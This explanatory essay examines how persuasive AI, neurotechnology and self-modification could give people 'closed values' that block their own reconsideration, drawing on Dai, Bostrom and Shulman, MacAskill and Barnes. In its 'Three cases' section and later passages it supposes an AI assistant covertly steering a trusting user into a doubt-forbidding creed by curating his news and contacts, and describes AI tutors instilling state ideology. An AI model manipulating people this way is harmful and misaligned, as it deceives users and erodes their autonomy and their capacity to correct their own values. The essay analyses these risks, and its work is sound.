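# Persuasion and mind-influence technology as a threat to value reflection and autonomy

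## What is the worry?

Mind-influence technology is any technical means of changing what people believe or value. It includes drugs, devices that act on the brain, AI systems that persuade and, if minds ever run on computers, direct edits to their code. Much of this could do people good, but the worry is that it could also lead someone to adopt a value that removes their desire to question that value. If the value is a mistake, they will not discover this, because doing so would take thinking they no longer want to do.

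People are often mistaken about what matters, but they can usually correct the mistake themselves. Those who gave their thirties to a career sometimes decide at forty-five that they gave it too much, perhaps after a parent's death, a novel or a bad year at work. Even someone in the grip of a habit usually keeps this ability. A smoker who hates smoking can look for help because part of her is already against it. But a person who has lost the wish to question a value may have no conflicting desire that would lead them to reconsider it. They feel fine, and if a friend asked, they would probably say that they see things more clearly than they used to.

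The friend might still notice that something had gone wrong and try to help, but the person would have no reason to welcome it and could easily take it for an attack. If the same value had spread to everyone nearby, no friend would notice the problem or try to help.

Sects and families have done this without technology, using talk, rewards and punishments. The fear is that better tools would make it much easier to bring about and much harder to reverse.

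### Where the idea came from

Fears of brainwashing are old, but the present version grew out of discussions about AI safety. *Human-AI Safety*, an index page on the internet forum LessWrong, lists two short posts from 13 and 16 December 2018 by Wei Dai, a regular contributor there. Much safety research at the time aimed to build AI that does what its users want, but Dai asked whether the users themselves were safe. Machine-learning systems can fail badly on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai suspected that human values have the same weakness. Even an AI that was trying to help might produce false moral arguments that hardly anyone could resist. People would also have a motive to use their own AIs to manipulate other people's values for their own advantage. Dai called such weaknesses "human safety problems" and returned to the theme in a 2021 post titled "Morality is Scary".

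*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) has a section headed "Mental malleability, persuasion, and lock-in". Bostrom and Shulman, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the first draft in 2020 and put the propositions forward tentatively, without fully endorsing them. The section lists ways in which minds could become easier to change, the good and harm that might follow, and some possible safeguards. Bostrom and Shulman end it by advising against making too many permanent choices early, and above all against changes that could "mistakenly eliminate the will to reverse them", a phrase that sums up the worry.

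Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, extends the same concern to a much longer timescale. MacAskill asks which events of this century could still shape civilisation in the very distant future. One candidate is what he calls strong self-modification. People can now alter their preferences only clumsily, for example by finding new friends, changing what they read, meditating or taking drugs. MacAskill expects that people will probably one day be able to choose precisely what to believe and want, and that some will use this ability to fix a belief or loyalty permanently. If those people also held power for an extremely long time, the result could be value lock-in, after which the values that guide powerful actors are very unlikely to leave a narrow range.

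These writers have somewhat different worries. Dai's is the broadest because it includes values that go wrong but could still be corrected later. MacAskill's depends on who holds power and for how long. Both share with Bostrom and Shulman the view that a change in someone's values can damage that person's ability to correct it, and this can happen even to a single person with no power.

### Five terms

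Value reflection is examining one's own values in the light of arguments, evidence and experience, with a real chance of changing them. Suppose a man who has always eaten meat visits a pig farm, argues about it with a cousin who raises pigs, reads a little, and asks himself whether he should keep eating meat. He may well decide to continue, but he has still reflected, because he could have decided to stop. A politician who rehearses answers to hostile questions before a debate may consider just as many arguments, but she is not reflecting if nothing she comes across could change her values.

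Closed values are values that forbid, punish or otherwise block their own reconsideration. Suppose a family has an old grudge against the neighbours, and when a daughter asks whether it is still worth keeping, the others treat her as a traitor. The grudge is closed because it now includes a rule against questioning it. A value can be held firmly without being closed. A pacifist, for example, may have rejected every case for war she has heard and still want to hear the next one. A closed value can also be a good one. Someone could be closed about kindness and right about it, but they would carry on in the same way if they were wrong.

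Persuasion is changing someone's mind through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. A woman who gets her brother to go to the dentist by describing her own root canal has persuaded him. An estate agent who invents a rival bidder to hurry a buyer into signing has also used persuasion. Most people would call the agent's trick manipulation, meaning influence that wrongs its target by misusing or bypassing their judgement, although philosophers dispute exactly what makes influence manipulative.

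Mind-influence technology overlaps with persuasion. Some of it, such as a drug or a brain implant, can change a mind without communicating anything, and some persuasion, such as a conversation between friends, involves no technology. A persuasive chatbot is both. So is a phone app that, at a smoker's request, sends her messages when she is most tempted to smoke, until she no longer wants cigarettes and is glad of the change. Bostrom and Shulman expect such tools to help people break unwanted habits and addictions, keep promises, and protect their higher ideals from passing temptation. The most far-reaching technologies they discuss would apply only to digital minds, which run on a computer, so someone could copy, save or edit them.

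Autonomy is governing one's life by one's own values. A woman who becomes a nurse because she cares about the work is autonomous in this sense, and she is less autonomous if she does it because her father would otherwise cut her off. The case is harder if she cares deeply about nursing because her father spent fifteen years making sure she would. Accounts of autonomy differ on whether her values are then her own and on how to decide.

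### Opinions, values and the willingness to reconsider

"It changed my mind" can describe three quite different events. Suppose a town councillor supports a new dam because she wants jobs for the valley.

She learns from an engineer's report that the dam will cost twice what she had thought, and stops believing that it will pay for itself. She still wants what she wanted before, but now thinks the dam is a poor way to get it.

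Or she spends a summer walking along the river and comes to care about it for its own sake, more than she cares about the jobs. One of her values has changed, so she will vote differently even if her view of the engineer's figures is the same as before.

Or she comes to feel that only a corrupt person would weigh a river against money. She stops reading the reports, avoids colleagues who want to discuss them, and is a little ashamed of having once been undecided. This time, her willingness to reconsider has changed. The same change could just as easily have favored the dam, if she had decided that only a traitor to the valley would consider the dam's drawbacks.

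Any of these changes can happen without the others. People often revise their opinions without changing their values. A religious convert may go through a complete change of values and remain as open to argument as before. A person can also lose the willingness to reconsider while keeping all their opinions and values. This loss is easy to miss because the person still says the same things, and it would show only if they met a good counterargument, which they may try to avoid.

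If a chatbot shifts people's views on a tax, that shows it can change their opinions, but leaves open whether it could change what they care about, or whether it could make them unwilling to think again.

Mistaken values are also corrected differently from false opinions. Events correct many false opinions, as when a dam costs twice what people expected, but they don't correct mistaken values in this way. People correct those, when they do, by thinking, talking to others and living with the results, which they must be willing to do. Losing that willingness therefore does a kind of damage that even a large change of opinion does not. It also leaves in place whatever errors the person had at the time.

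### Three cases

In the first case, a man has used an AI assistant for years. It does his taxes, it drafted difficult letters when his mother was ill, and he trusts it more than he trusts most people. Over about two years, it leads him towards a creed without telling him. It chooses which articles to summarise, reminds him to answer some friends and not others, and slants how it explains his bad days. The creed teaches that doubt is a moral failing, and he comes to believe this too. He is content and would say he reasoned his way there, but if someone had shown him at the start where this was going, he would have refused. The case doesn't specify who, if anyone, intended this. It might have been the company or someone who paid the company, or the assistant might have drifted into it while trying to please him. Dai's posts allowed for both intended and unintended harm.

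In the second case, a woman deliberately closes her own mind. Forethought gives the example of a religious zealot who chooses to be so certain that no new evidence could ever rationally change the belief. Suppose this woman already has the faith, watched her brother lose his, and fears that she will lose hers too. She can use a technology to fix her conviction in place, by altering her brain or, if she is a digital mind, by editing the code she runs on. She understands what it does, including that she will not want to undo it afterwards, and she goes ahead. MacAskill expects that in real life social pressure would often play a part in such choices, though she faces none. The technology leaves her creed unchanged but removes the possibility of her leaving it.

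The third case involves no special technology. A child grows up in a closed community where the school, the songs, the friendships and eventually the marriages all belong to one faith. The adults teach that questioning the faith is a sin and that those who leave lose their families. They love the child and believe everything they teach, and most of them grew up the same way. They don't hide things the way the assistant does, since they teach openly and would happily explain what they are doing and why.

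Suppose that all three people end up with the same creed and equally little wish to examine it. Any moral difference between the cases would then have to lie in how each person came to hold it, and the histories differ in several ways that do not all group the cases alike. The believer agreed to what happened to her, but the user and the child did not. Concealment was essential in the user's case, played little part in the child's, and played none in the believer's. Technology instilled the creed in both adults, while the child was taught it. Both adults also had an earlier outlook from which they could have objected. The user would have objected if he had known, whereas the believer considered the prospect and wanted it. The child had no earlier values for the teaching to override, and we can only guess what values the child might have formed in another home.

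## How can values protect themselves from being reconsidered?

The user, the believer and the child all end up with a creed they have little wish to examine. That reluctance lasts partly because people judge a possible change in their values by the values they already have. A creed may also include a ready answer to anything its critics say. And the people around a doubter can punish doubt so severely, through guilt or the loss of family, that hardly anyone risks it.

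### Wanting to keep wanting

A preference is self-protective if it includes the wish to keep that preference. MacAskill's example in the Forethought essay is someone who wants to obey a favoured religious teacher and also wants "to keep having this preference". People who give themselves a preference like that probably won't undo it later, even if they could.

The wish to obey already gives this person a reason to resist change. Suppose she is offered a year at a university abroad and suspects that by the end she would no longer care what the teacher says. She would then come home and ignore him, which is a bad outcome by her present values, so she turns the offer down. She would do this even without a rule against questioning the teacher, because she wants to obey, expects that she would disobey if she stopped wanting to, and cares how she behaves next year as well as today. Most values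 work like this, including good ones. A father who loves his children would refuse a pill that made him stop loving them, even if he believed he would be perfectly happy afterwards, and few people would think worse of him for it.

Because she also wishes to keep the preference, she would stay at home even if the teacher died, since she would count losing the preference as a loss in itself. Without that wish, she would have reason to guard her obedience only while he was there to obey, and could go abroad with a clear conscience after his death.

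People don't always want to keep their present values. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a man called Giang who values seriousness in everything and wishes he valued it slightly less. His friend Gail has the balance about right, and he expects to pick up her tastes if he sees more of her. Pettigrew also describes Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement that sends 10% of his pension payments to charity after he retires. He wants to sign, although he knows that by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children. The agreement would keep him from getting the money back, but it wouldn't control what he values, so he could still conclude that he had been foolish to sign.

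Pettigrew's main question is which self should decide. In his example, Aneri is choosing between police training and a conservation job. She knows that police work would frustrate her as she is now, but that the training would probably make her value conformity more, and that she would then suit the police very slightly better than she now suits conservation. Her present values therefore favour conservation, while the values she would have in each job narrowly favour the police. Pettigrew proposes using a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. A person with a self-protective preference gives no weight to a future self who has lost that preference.

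Protecting values from reconsideration can look like a duty, though it can also look selfish or timid. MacAskill asks whether anyone would want to risk a fascist regime later taking over their society. If not, leaving values open to change seems morally reckless. He then asks the same question from the point of view of a fascist, who would not want to risk communism or liberal democracy replacing the regime.

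### Drift or discovery

Suppose a woman holds value A and thinks there is a 30% chance that reflection would move her to value B. A future in which she lives by the right value scores 10, and one in which she lives by the wrong value scores 0.

She might see the change as drift, believing that A is the right value and that she would be wrong to hold B. Keeping A is then worth 10. Reflecting gives her a 70% chance of 10 and a 30% chance of 0, an expected value of 7, so she refuses to reflect.

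Or she might see it as discovery. There is a 30% chance that B has been right all along, and she would find out by reflecting. Keeping A now gives her a 70% chance of living by the right value, so it is worth 7. Reflecting is worth 10, because she ends up with the right value either way.

| | If a change would be drift | If a change would be discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 10 | 7 |
| Reflect | 7 | 10 |

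The value A and her chance of changing her mind are the same in both columns. The only difference is whether she thinks she could be wrong about A.

Most people would be unsure which column they were in. Let *p* be the chance that a change of mind, if it came, would be a discovery. Keeping A is then worth 10 − 3*p* and reflecting is worth 7 + 3*p*, and these are equal when *p* is one half. So she should reflect if she thinks a change of mind is more likely to correct her than to corrupt her. The 30% affects how much is at stake, but not which choice is better.

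So someone who wants to close her mind could persuade her either that A cannot be wrong or that her own reasoning is weak and clever people will lead it astray. The second belief doesn't require her to be arrogant, and a modest person may find it quite easy to accept. It is sometimes true, since anyone about to spend a weekend with a skilled recruiter for a pyramid scheme has good reason to expect that a change of mind would be a mistake.

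Giving weight to her future self's values, as Pettigrew suggests, would not be enough to make her prefer reflection in this example. Suppose she is certain that A is right but gives half the weight to a later self who would score life under B as 10. A future under B is then worth 5 to her instead of 0, and reflecting is worth 8.5, still less than the 10 she gets by keeping A. To prefer reflection, she also has to think that the later self might be right.

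The example doesn't need much objectivism about values. Some philosophers would object that values can't be right or wrong, so "discovery" is the wrong word. Pettigrew finds the objectivism behind the "One True Utility" solution to the problem of changing selves implausibly strong. But someone who denies that there are moral facts can still think that she has overlooked something, and that she would reject A if she had lived with its effects or heard the other side. She can be wrong about that, and reflection could show her that she is.

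### When is information worth having?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, which seems to settle the matter in favour of reflection. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, whose paper appeared in 1931.

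Suppose the trip is worth 10 to him in fine weather and −6 in rain, staying at home is worth 0, and the chance of fine weather is one half. If he has to decide now, he should go, because going has an expected utility of 2. If he can first read a free, perfectly accurate forecast, he goes only if it predicts fine weather, and his expected utility rises to 5.

In general, let the Hᵢ be the ways the world might be, let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act *j* if Hᵢ is true, and let the Eₖ be the possible results of looking. Then:

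- acting now is worth maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ
- looking first is worth Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

Looking first can't be worth less than acting now, because an agent who looks can pick the best act for each result, while an agent who acts now must pick one act for all possible results. If the same act would be best whatever the result, looking first and acting now are worth the same.

The theorem's proof uses the same utilities, uᵢⱼ, in both expressions. The agent scores the outcome with them today, and her later self uses them to choose. If looking changes what she wants, her later self will choose by new utilities, and the proof fails. The theorem therefore doesn't show that everybody should listen to an argument, even though listening often takes little effort. Suppose that reading the forecast made the photographer lose interest in photography, so that he would stay at home in any weather.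 By his present values, reading it is worth 0 and setting off without it is worth 2, so he should not read it.

He is like the woman who sees a change in her values as drift. The woman who sees it as discovery has fixed utilities, since she wants to live by the right value, whichever it turns out to be. For her, "A is right" and "B is right" are hypotheses about the world, like fine weather and rain, so the theorem applies and she should reflect. Good's theorem therefore gives people a reason to reflect on their values only if they already think those values might be mistaken.

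The theorem also has two practical conditions. Looking must not itself make the agent worse off, and she must expect her later self to draw the right conclusions from what she sees. Groups that want to keep their members can keep both conditions from being met.

### Explaining the critics away

The woman obeys her teacher because she believes that he knows what God wants. If she came to doubt that, she might soon stop wanting to obey him, so it helps the teacher if she has a way to discount evidence against it.

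People may never reconsider their values if they don't hear objections to them or don't trust those who object. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen (2020) calls a group an "epistemic bubble" if its members don't hear outside voices and an "echo chamber" if they have learned to distrust them. A village with a single newspaper may be in a bubble, and a visitor could burst it by leaving a city paper on a café table. If the villagers have been taught that city papers print lies, the visitor's paper probably won't change their minds and may make them trust their own paper more. Nguyen compares teaching this distrust to some accounts of how cults indoctrinate people, because those who distrust every outsider have to rely on insiders for almost everything they know.

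That distrust can also arise outside cults. A man who tells a new friend "my sister will say I owe her money, but I don't" begins to create it. In *Evidential Preemption*, Begby (2021) uses the title phrase for making a claim while warning that others will deny it. Begby argues that if it is rational to accept the claim on the speaker's word, it is rational to accept the warning too. When the sister later says that her brother owes her money, the friend already expects it, so her words have lost their force as evidence.

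Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a believer is 80% sure of her creed, or odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. She then hears a former member speak against it. If she thinks such testimony is four times as likely when the creed is false as when it is true, the odds fall to 1 to 1 and her confidence to 50%.

Now suppose her teacher had told her that the faithful always attract accusers. She would then expect to hear such testimony equally often whether the creed were true or false, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and she is still 80% sure. If the teacher had also taught her that the truth attracts more accusers than error does, she might think the testimony one and a half times as likely if the creed is true as if it is false. The odds would then rise to 6 to 1, and she would be about 86% sure.

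The gap widens quickly with more critics. After both hear the same five independent critics, the believer who had no warning is less than 1% sure of the creed, while the believer who counts criticism as confirmation is about 97% sure.

Whether the warning should have this effect is disputed. Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, agrees that speakers often use the tactic, but argues against Begby's view of how it affects later testimony. The answer seems to depend largely on the case. If the teacher has enemies who would lie about him, hostile stories are weak evidence, and the believer is right not to change her mind. But anyone who makes a controversial claim can predict opposition to it, and a fraud has more reason than most to do so. A warning also weakens some kinds of evidence more than others. "People will call me a thief" weakens an accusation of theft much more than it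 weakens an incriminating bank statement.

If criticism raises a consistent person's confidence in her creed, a lack of criticism must lower it. Suppose she expects critics to speak up with 90% probability if the creed is true and 60% if it is false, which gives the ratio of one and a half. Silence then has a probability of 10% if the creed is true and 40% if it is false, so a year without criticism should lower her confidence from 80% to 50%. A believer who feels vindicated both when critics attack and when they stop has made a mistake about probability.

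*On epistemic black holes* (Boudry and Hofhuis, 2024) describes belief systems that explain the lack of evidence for them by positing intelligent agents who are deliberately hiding, such as the members of a secret conspiracy. If the conspirators are competent, investigators will find nothing, so finding nothing doesn't count against the theory. It doesn't count for the theory either, although believers often treat it as if it did. Boudry and Hofhuis call belief systems "self-sealing" when they have defences against criticism. Believers sometimes add these defences later, as when a dowser fails a test and blames the sceptic in the room. Other defences are part of the doctrine from the start. If a creed teaches that a demon plants doubts in people's minds, its followers have an explanation for each doubt before they feel it.

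Distrust of outsiders can also be sensible. *From belief polarization to echo chambers*, a paper in *Episteme*, argues that people who seek out echo chambers need not be irrational, since this may be their best protection where organised deception is widespread. Similarly, in the drift-or-discovery example, refusing to listen was the right choice for someone who expected to end up worse informed. But a person inside an echo chamber learns who the deceivers are from the other people inside it. If they lied to her, she could reason well from what she has and still have no good way to find out.

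### When doubt is a betrayal

Good's theorem applies only if examining the evidence carries no penalty, and in many groups the penalty is severe. Suppose a believer is 80% sure of her creed. If it is false, finding out would be worth 10 to her, because she could stop giving it her evenings and savings. Since she sees a 20% chance that it is false, reading a critical book has an expected benefit of at most 2. If the other members would stop speaking to her when they found the book, and she puts that loss at 5 and the chance of discovery at one half, her expected loss is 2.5. This exceeds the benefit, so she doesn't read the book. Her decision is not a mistake, and it did not require anyone to change her opinion of the creed.

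If her neighbours make the same calculation, they may all have doubts without mentioning them. To each of them, the others then seem to have no doubts, which is a reason to think that the creed is true.

Fear of discovery may not stop a believer from reading a forbidden book in secret, so a group can also teach that doubt itself is a sin. She then feels guilty as soon as she begins to wonder whether the creed is true, even if no one is watching and even if she later decides that it is. The child in the closed community grows up with both the fear and the guilt. The user of the AI assistant faces only the guilt, but that may be enough to keep him from reconsidering his values, since he is alone with the assistant for most of the day.

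Ideological fanaticism takes this to an extreme. It combines absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence, all of which make doubt harder. Rudolf Hess declared that the Führer was always right, and the Khmer Rouge had a slogan that their organisation could not make mistakes. If the authority can't be wrong, the doubter must be. Fanatics who divide the world into two camps also see doubt as a step towards the enemy, and they often treat people with similar beliefs as enemies too. Stalin had Trotskyists shot, and ISIS murdered other Muslims for being insufficiently pious. Members compete to prove their loyalty by adopting more extreme views and punishing smaller lapses, so a remark that was harmless one year can be dangerous the next.

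Certainty matters most in keeping people from reconsidering their values. A person who shared a movement's hatreds and its taste for violence without its certainty would be dangerous, but an argument might still change his mind.

Fanatics also have a great deal to lose by thinking again. If an old ruler who has had thousands of people tortured for the faith gave it up, he would have to accept that his heroes were wrong, that many of his victims were right, and that his life's work was a series of pointless crimes. Even someone who wished him well might hesitate to tell him. Some proposals for aligning AI would have a system interpret its user's wishes by asking, roughly, what he would want if he were more the person he wishes to be. That doesn't help much with the ruler, because he may wish to be more devout.

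### Firm convictions and leaky creeds

A firm conviction, like that of the pacifist who still wants to hear the next case for war, responds to evidence, while a closed value does not. A woman who is 99.9% sure of something and weighs criticism honestly would drop to just below 50% after hearing five independent critics, each with testimony four times as likely if she is wrong as if she is right. The believer who had learned to expect critics was only 80% sure, but hearing five hundred of them would not change her confidence.

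Under Bayes' rule, a belief can be immovable in three ways. The believer may be 100% certain, as MacAskill's zealot chooses to be, in which case no evidence can shift her. She may think that every possible piece of evidence is equally likely whether she is right or wrong. Or she may never look at any evidence. The most obvious objection to the idea of closed values is that real people seldom manage any of these completely. Members of a creed pick up other beliefs that don't fit it, and every closed community has people who leave. In an analysis that the Pew Research Center published in August 2023, 40% of Chinese Communist Party members believed in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism. The party itself has long since dropped most of what Mao demanded of it.

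Surveys can also make people seem less open to changing their minds than they are. In the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022, more than 90% of respondents in Pakistan and more than half of those in Iran agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. Many of them presumably still change their minds about plenty of things, including what their religion requires.

Closure does come in degrees, and this objection weakens any claim that a creed has trapped its members for good. It gives less support to the idea that partial closure is harmless, since a woman who leaves a sect at sixty may have spent forty years in it.

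The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons and Nazi Germany built the V-2 rocket, which neither could have done if its engineers had rejected evidence as disloyal. Both regimes let people reason freely about what they needed to get right to win wars, but punished them for reasoning the same way about whom the regime should kill. Events will correct a bad rocket design but not a mistaken value, so a group can stay well informed about the physical world and still keep its values closed to reconsideration.

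## How could technology lead people to adopt closed values?

Distrust of critics, guilt and the fear of losing their family can keep people in a creed. Until now, it has mostly been parents, teachers, preachers and sometimes armies who brought them to it. Bostrom and Shulman list five ways in which advanced AI could make minds easier to change or replace, with or without consent. AIs, or people using them, might be extremely persuasive. Neurotechnology might give fairly fine control over what a person wants. Someone might reprogram the goals of a digital mind, or experiment on exact copies of it to find its weak points. Or they might replace the mind by giving its hardware to a copy of a different one.

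People could use these tools on others or on themselves, and some of the changes might happen without anybody wanting them.

### Becoming the source a person trusts most

An AI assistant could change a person's views without winning an argument. Someone whose assistant does his taxes correctly may come to trust it about things he can't check. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) describes a similar product, which answers everyday questions accurately and generally sounds wise. People ask it before their friends when they don't know something, let it filter their news, and would find it a nuisance to switch to another one. An AI companion could gain the same influence through affection. Barnes suggests that after some months a person might grow fond of it and pick up its opinions, as people do with a charismatic and opinionated partner, except that whoever ran the companion would choose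 the opinions.

Companies, governments and religious movements would all have reasons to train AI to persuade people, and the training data would be fairly cheap. Barnes calculates that a developer with $100 million could buy 30 million ten-minute conversations by paying people $20 an hour to chat with an AI and then report what they think.

Conversations with an AI assistant can have a lasting effect on people who come back before the effect of the last one wears off. Suppose each weekly talk adds one unit of conviction, and half the total fades before the next. The user's conviction is 1 after the first talk, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third. Eventually it is about 2 just after each talk and 1 just before the next. If he stopped talking to the assistant, he would drift back to where he began, but it no longer reminds him to answer messages from the friends who might suggest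 stopping.

That would let the assistant influence his opinions. But his values would become closed only if he also accepted a reason not to look elsewhere, such as the creed's teaching that doubt is a moral failing. He would then avoid other sources on his own.

The plan could easily go wrong before then. He might use two assistants that disagree with each other, or his wife might disagree with the one he uses. Barnes points out that the developer also has a measurement problem. It is easy to ask people what they think right after a chat, but their answers may not match what they really believe, let alone what they will believe and do next year. Training on those answers could produce an AI that is very good at getting people to agree with it, but only briefly.

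### Reasons to doubt it

Our ancestors gained by manipulating one another and lost by being manipulated, so Barnes infers that evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted party to change how a person acts in important matters. The historical record mostly fits this. MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War programme of mind-control experiments, had little success, although Barnes's impression is that the CIA didn't run it very carefully. Only about 5% of Americans switched the party they leaned towards between 2011 and 2017, which would be surprising if a well-made film or advertisement could convert people.

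*Automated Influence and Value Collapse* (White, 2024) makes a related case against the claim that apps and targeted advertisements control their users. About a third of clicks on display advertisements are accidental or come from bots, and a 2009 study found that around 8% of users accounted for 85% of clicks.

The evolutionary argument is strong when applied to strangers but much weaker when applied to an adviser who has been right for years. People have always had to learn from those they trust, and it is sensible to judge advisers by whether they are right about things one can check. An AI can pass that test honestly and then mislead people about things they can't check. Barnes adds that some brain injuries and illnesses leave people certain of things that all the evidence contradicts, such as that impostors have replaced their families. Producing a chosen belief looks harder than producing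 one of these delusions, but Barnes wonders whether beliefs about whom to trust might be among the easier ones to alter, and whether cults already do this.

In 2021, Barnes made cautious forecasts about what developers could build with roughly $100 million of effort beyond general progress in AI, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. Barnes gave a 30% chance to the companion, 30% to the assistant, and 15% to a more powerful persuader. Half the people who talked to this persuader would come to trust it above every other source for the next few days, even after a warning that it might lie. Barnes called the forecasts "very made-up numbers" and estimated that the threat from persuasive AI was perhaps a tenth of that from AI systems that seek power for themselves. Because the forecasts include a deadline, a low figure may mean only that Barnes expected more dangerous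 kinds of AI to arrive soon after the persuasive kind, and it doesn't measure the chance that such persuasion is possible at all.

A year earlier, in *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) had also rejected the most dramatic version, in which AI-powered propaganda drives the world insane. Kokotajlo expected persuasion to improve gradually while defences improved too, leaving society somewhat, but not massively, worse at working out what is true.

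Even gradual change can leave much of a population with closed values if it runs in one direction. If 1% of a country's open-minded people closed their minds each year and nobody ever reopened theirs, about 40% of the country would be closed-minded after fifty years. If 3% of the closed-minded also reopened their minds each year, the share would never pass 25%. Knowing that change will be slow is therefore not enough to predict how many people will end up closed-minded, because that also depends heavily on how many reopen their minds.

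Defences also may not keep up. Dai argued in 2018 that attackers have the easier job, since they can test whether a manipulation worked by checking whether the target now accepts the intended values. A defender has to tell manipulation from a good argument, and nobody has a reliable test for that.

### Changes people choose for themselves

Being wary of strangers doesn't protect people who use the technology to change their own motives. Bostrom and Shulman worry that these users might fail to foresee a practical or philosophical drawback, and that their new motives would then leave them unwilling to change back.

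Suppose a 30-year-old lawyer hates her hours and pays for a treatment that makes her love the work. She plans to reverse it once she makes partner, and she correctly predicts her income, her sleep and her chances of promotion. But when she makes partner at 38, the thought of no longer loving the work horrifies her. She wrongly assumed that when the time came to decide whether to reverse the treatment, she would still want what she wanted at 30.

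She could have asked earlier customers, but nearly all of them would have recommended it. They would be equally pleased whether the treatment had improved their lives or only stopped them minding, so their satisfaction is almost useless as evidence. Their husbands and wives might have been better people to ask.

This may not close anyone's values, because a strong new motive doesn't necessarily make a person resist changing it. The lawyer might love the work and still wonder whether she should. The effect might also fade, as the effects of many drugs do, leaving her free to decide again.

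The believer does not make this mistake, because she knows she won't want to undo the change and wants it for that reason. Few people may go so far, but many might take smaller steps in the same direction. In a pessimistic scenario, Barnes imagines people using AI to entrench views they already hold, with a virtual preacher to help them keep their faith or a political coach to tell them when to rebuke their friends. They could stop at any point, but each step changes the person who will choose the next one. Someone who has made himself slightly more devout, for example, will judge the next offer by slightly more devout standards. MacAskill's Forethought essay makes the same point about self-modification in general, that people's final values could depend heavily on their first few choices even if they never lock anything in.

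People may also want reflection only within limits. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such people to politicians, who pick advisers that share their worldview and ask those advisers how to put it into practice. A religious person might ask a very capable AI what her faith requires, but never whether it is true. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would find open-ended moral reflection confusing or senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see the person they would become through it as alien and unwelcome.

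### Contests of loyalty

Other people can push someone towards a choice they would not have made alone. Bostrom and Shulman mention pressure from employers, religious authorities, political movements, friends and family, and they particularly fear a spiral in which members of rival factions adopt ever more extreme loyalties. MacAskill's example in the Forethought essay is a political extremist who proves his commitment by giving himself an irrevocable preference for his party. MacAskill thinks ordinary communities might also press their members to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of whatever the community considers racist, say, or communist.

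Dai has described how closed values could spread through competition for status. People gain status in many groups by showing faith or loyalty, so some will ask an AI to help strengthen theirs. Others will see the rewards and do the same to avoid looking like the least committed member, even if they don't want closed values.

A permanent change to one's own mind would be strong proof of loyalty if others could inspect it, because it demands much more than a verbal pledge. Suppose a party has ten members whose loyalty runs from 1 to 10. The leaders can't see anyone's loyalty, so they treat every member as average, a 5.5. The member at 10 finds this insulting and has the procedure. The average among the other nine is now 5, so the member at 9 has more reason to do the same. Once the five most loyal members have had it, the leaders rate everyone else at 3. The member at 5 liked the party well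 enough and had no wish to alter his brain. Although nobody has ordered him to have the procedure, he now has to choose between it and a reputation as a probable traitor.

The result is hard to reverse because those who went first can no longer want to reverse it, and they are now the most trusted people in the party. They may also see anyone who proposes stopping the practice as disloyal.

One weakness is that groups change what they reward. Communists who had spent years denouncing fascism had to defend the Soviet pact with Hitler in August 1939, and any who had made their anti-fascism permanent would have been in serious trouble. An ambitious member therefore has a reason to keep his opinions flexible. But he could instead fix his loyalty to the party, as MacAskill's extremist does, and follow it through every change of line, which leaders would presumably prefer.

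The contest also requires proof that members have undergone the procedure. If they could fake it, most probably would, and the leaders would again have to guess who is loyal. People already fake plenty of loyalty. Barnes suggests that many absurd-seeming beliefs are signals of group membership and have little effect on what people do, although the more people profess them, the more likely it is that somebody takes them seriously.

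### Coercion by states and criminals

Governments have long been able to make people conform outwardly, and this pressure can eventually change what people believe. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of polygamy, which was a defining feature of the Mormon Church until 1890. That year, under intense pressure from the US federal government, the church's president announced that God had told him to end the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

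The government could stop the marriages, but it could not directly change anyone's mind about them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that future governments might be able to instil loyalty to themselves, and that criminals might use similar methods to exploit their victims. Swindlers today risk a victim realising what happened and calling the police, but a victim whose trust had been made permanent would defend the swindler instead.

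Technology that shapes people's values would appeal to a government because people who might otherwise overthrow it would no longer want to. MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that a future dictatorship's subjects would probably approve of it, rather than secretly hate it as most people imagine, because the rulers would have designed them that way. Such a regime would hardly need to watch its citizens. He also points out that much scientific progress may come from older generations dying and younger ones growing up with different views, and that moral progress may work the same way. A society that chose its children's values in advance could lose this source of correction even without a dictator.

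Short of designing people, a state would probably start with schools and chatbots. Barnes sketched a bad and a good version of this future. In the bad one, AI tutors instil the official ideology in pupils, while researchers spend years learning which tactics work, partly by predicting from pupils' conversations who will join the party and who will protest. In the good one, the propaganda is so clumsy that people laugh at it, the tutors are no better at instilling the ideology than existing state schools, and citizens repeat the official line in public without believing it.

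In one respect, threats make people less likely to adopt closed values. Frightened people will claim to believe whatever the state wants, so the state can't easily tell which of its methods change minds and which only make people lie. A device that could read sincere belief from the brain would remove that difficulty, and might be more useful to a dictator than a better argument.

### Changes that nobody intends

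Persuasive technology would help some ideologies spread even if nobody planned for it to. Barnes points out that ideologies already compete for followers, and that the successful ones tend to urge members to convert others and discourage them from leaving. This effect is currently limited, partly because children pick up their parents' beliefs imperfectly and partly because being true helps an idea spread. Better persuasion could weaken both limits.

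Suppose two creeds start with 1,000 members each, and each gains 5 new members a year for every 100 it has. The first lets people leave freely and loses 4 in every 100 each year. The second teaches members to distrust outsiders and loses 3. After fifty years, the first has about 1,600 members and the second about 2,700. If the second also used AI to answer members' doubts, and so lost only 1 in 100, it would have about 7,100. In this calculation, growth doesn't depend on whether either creed is true, and members of the second may sincerely think they are helping one another through difficult times.

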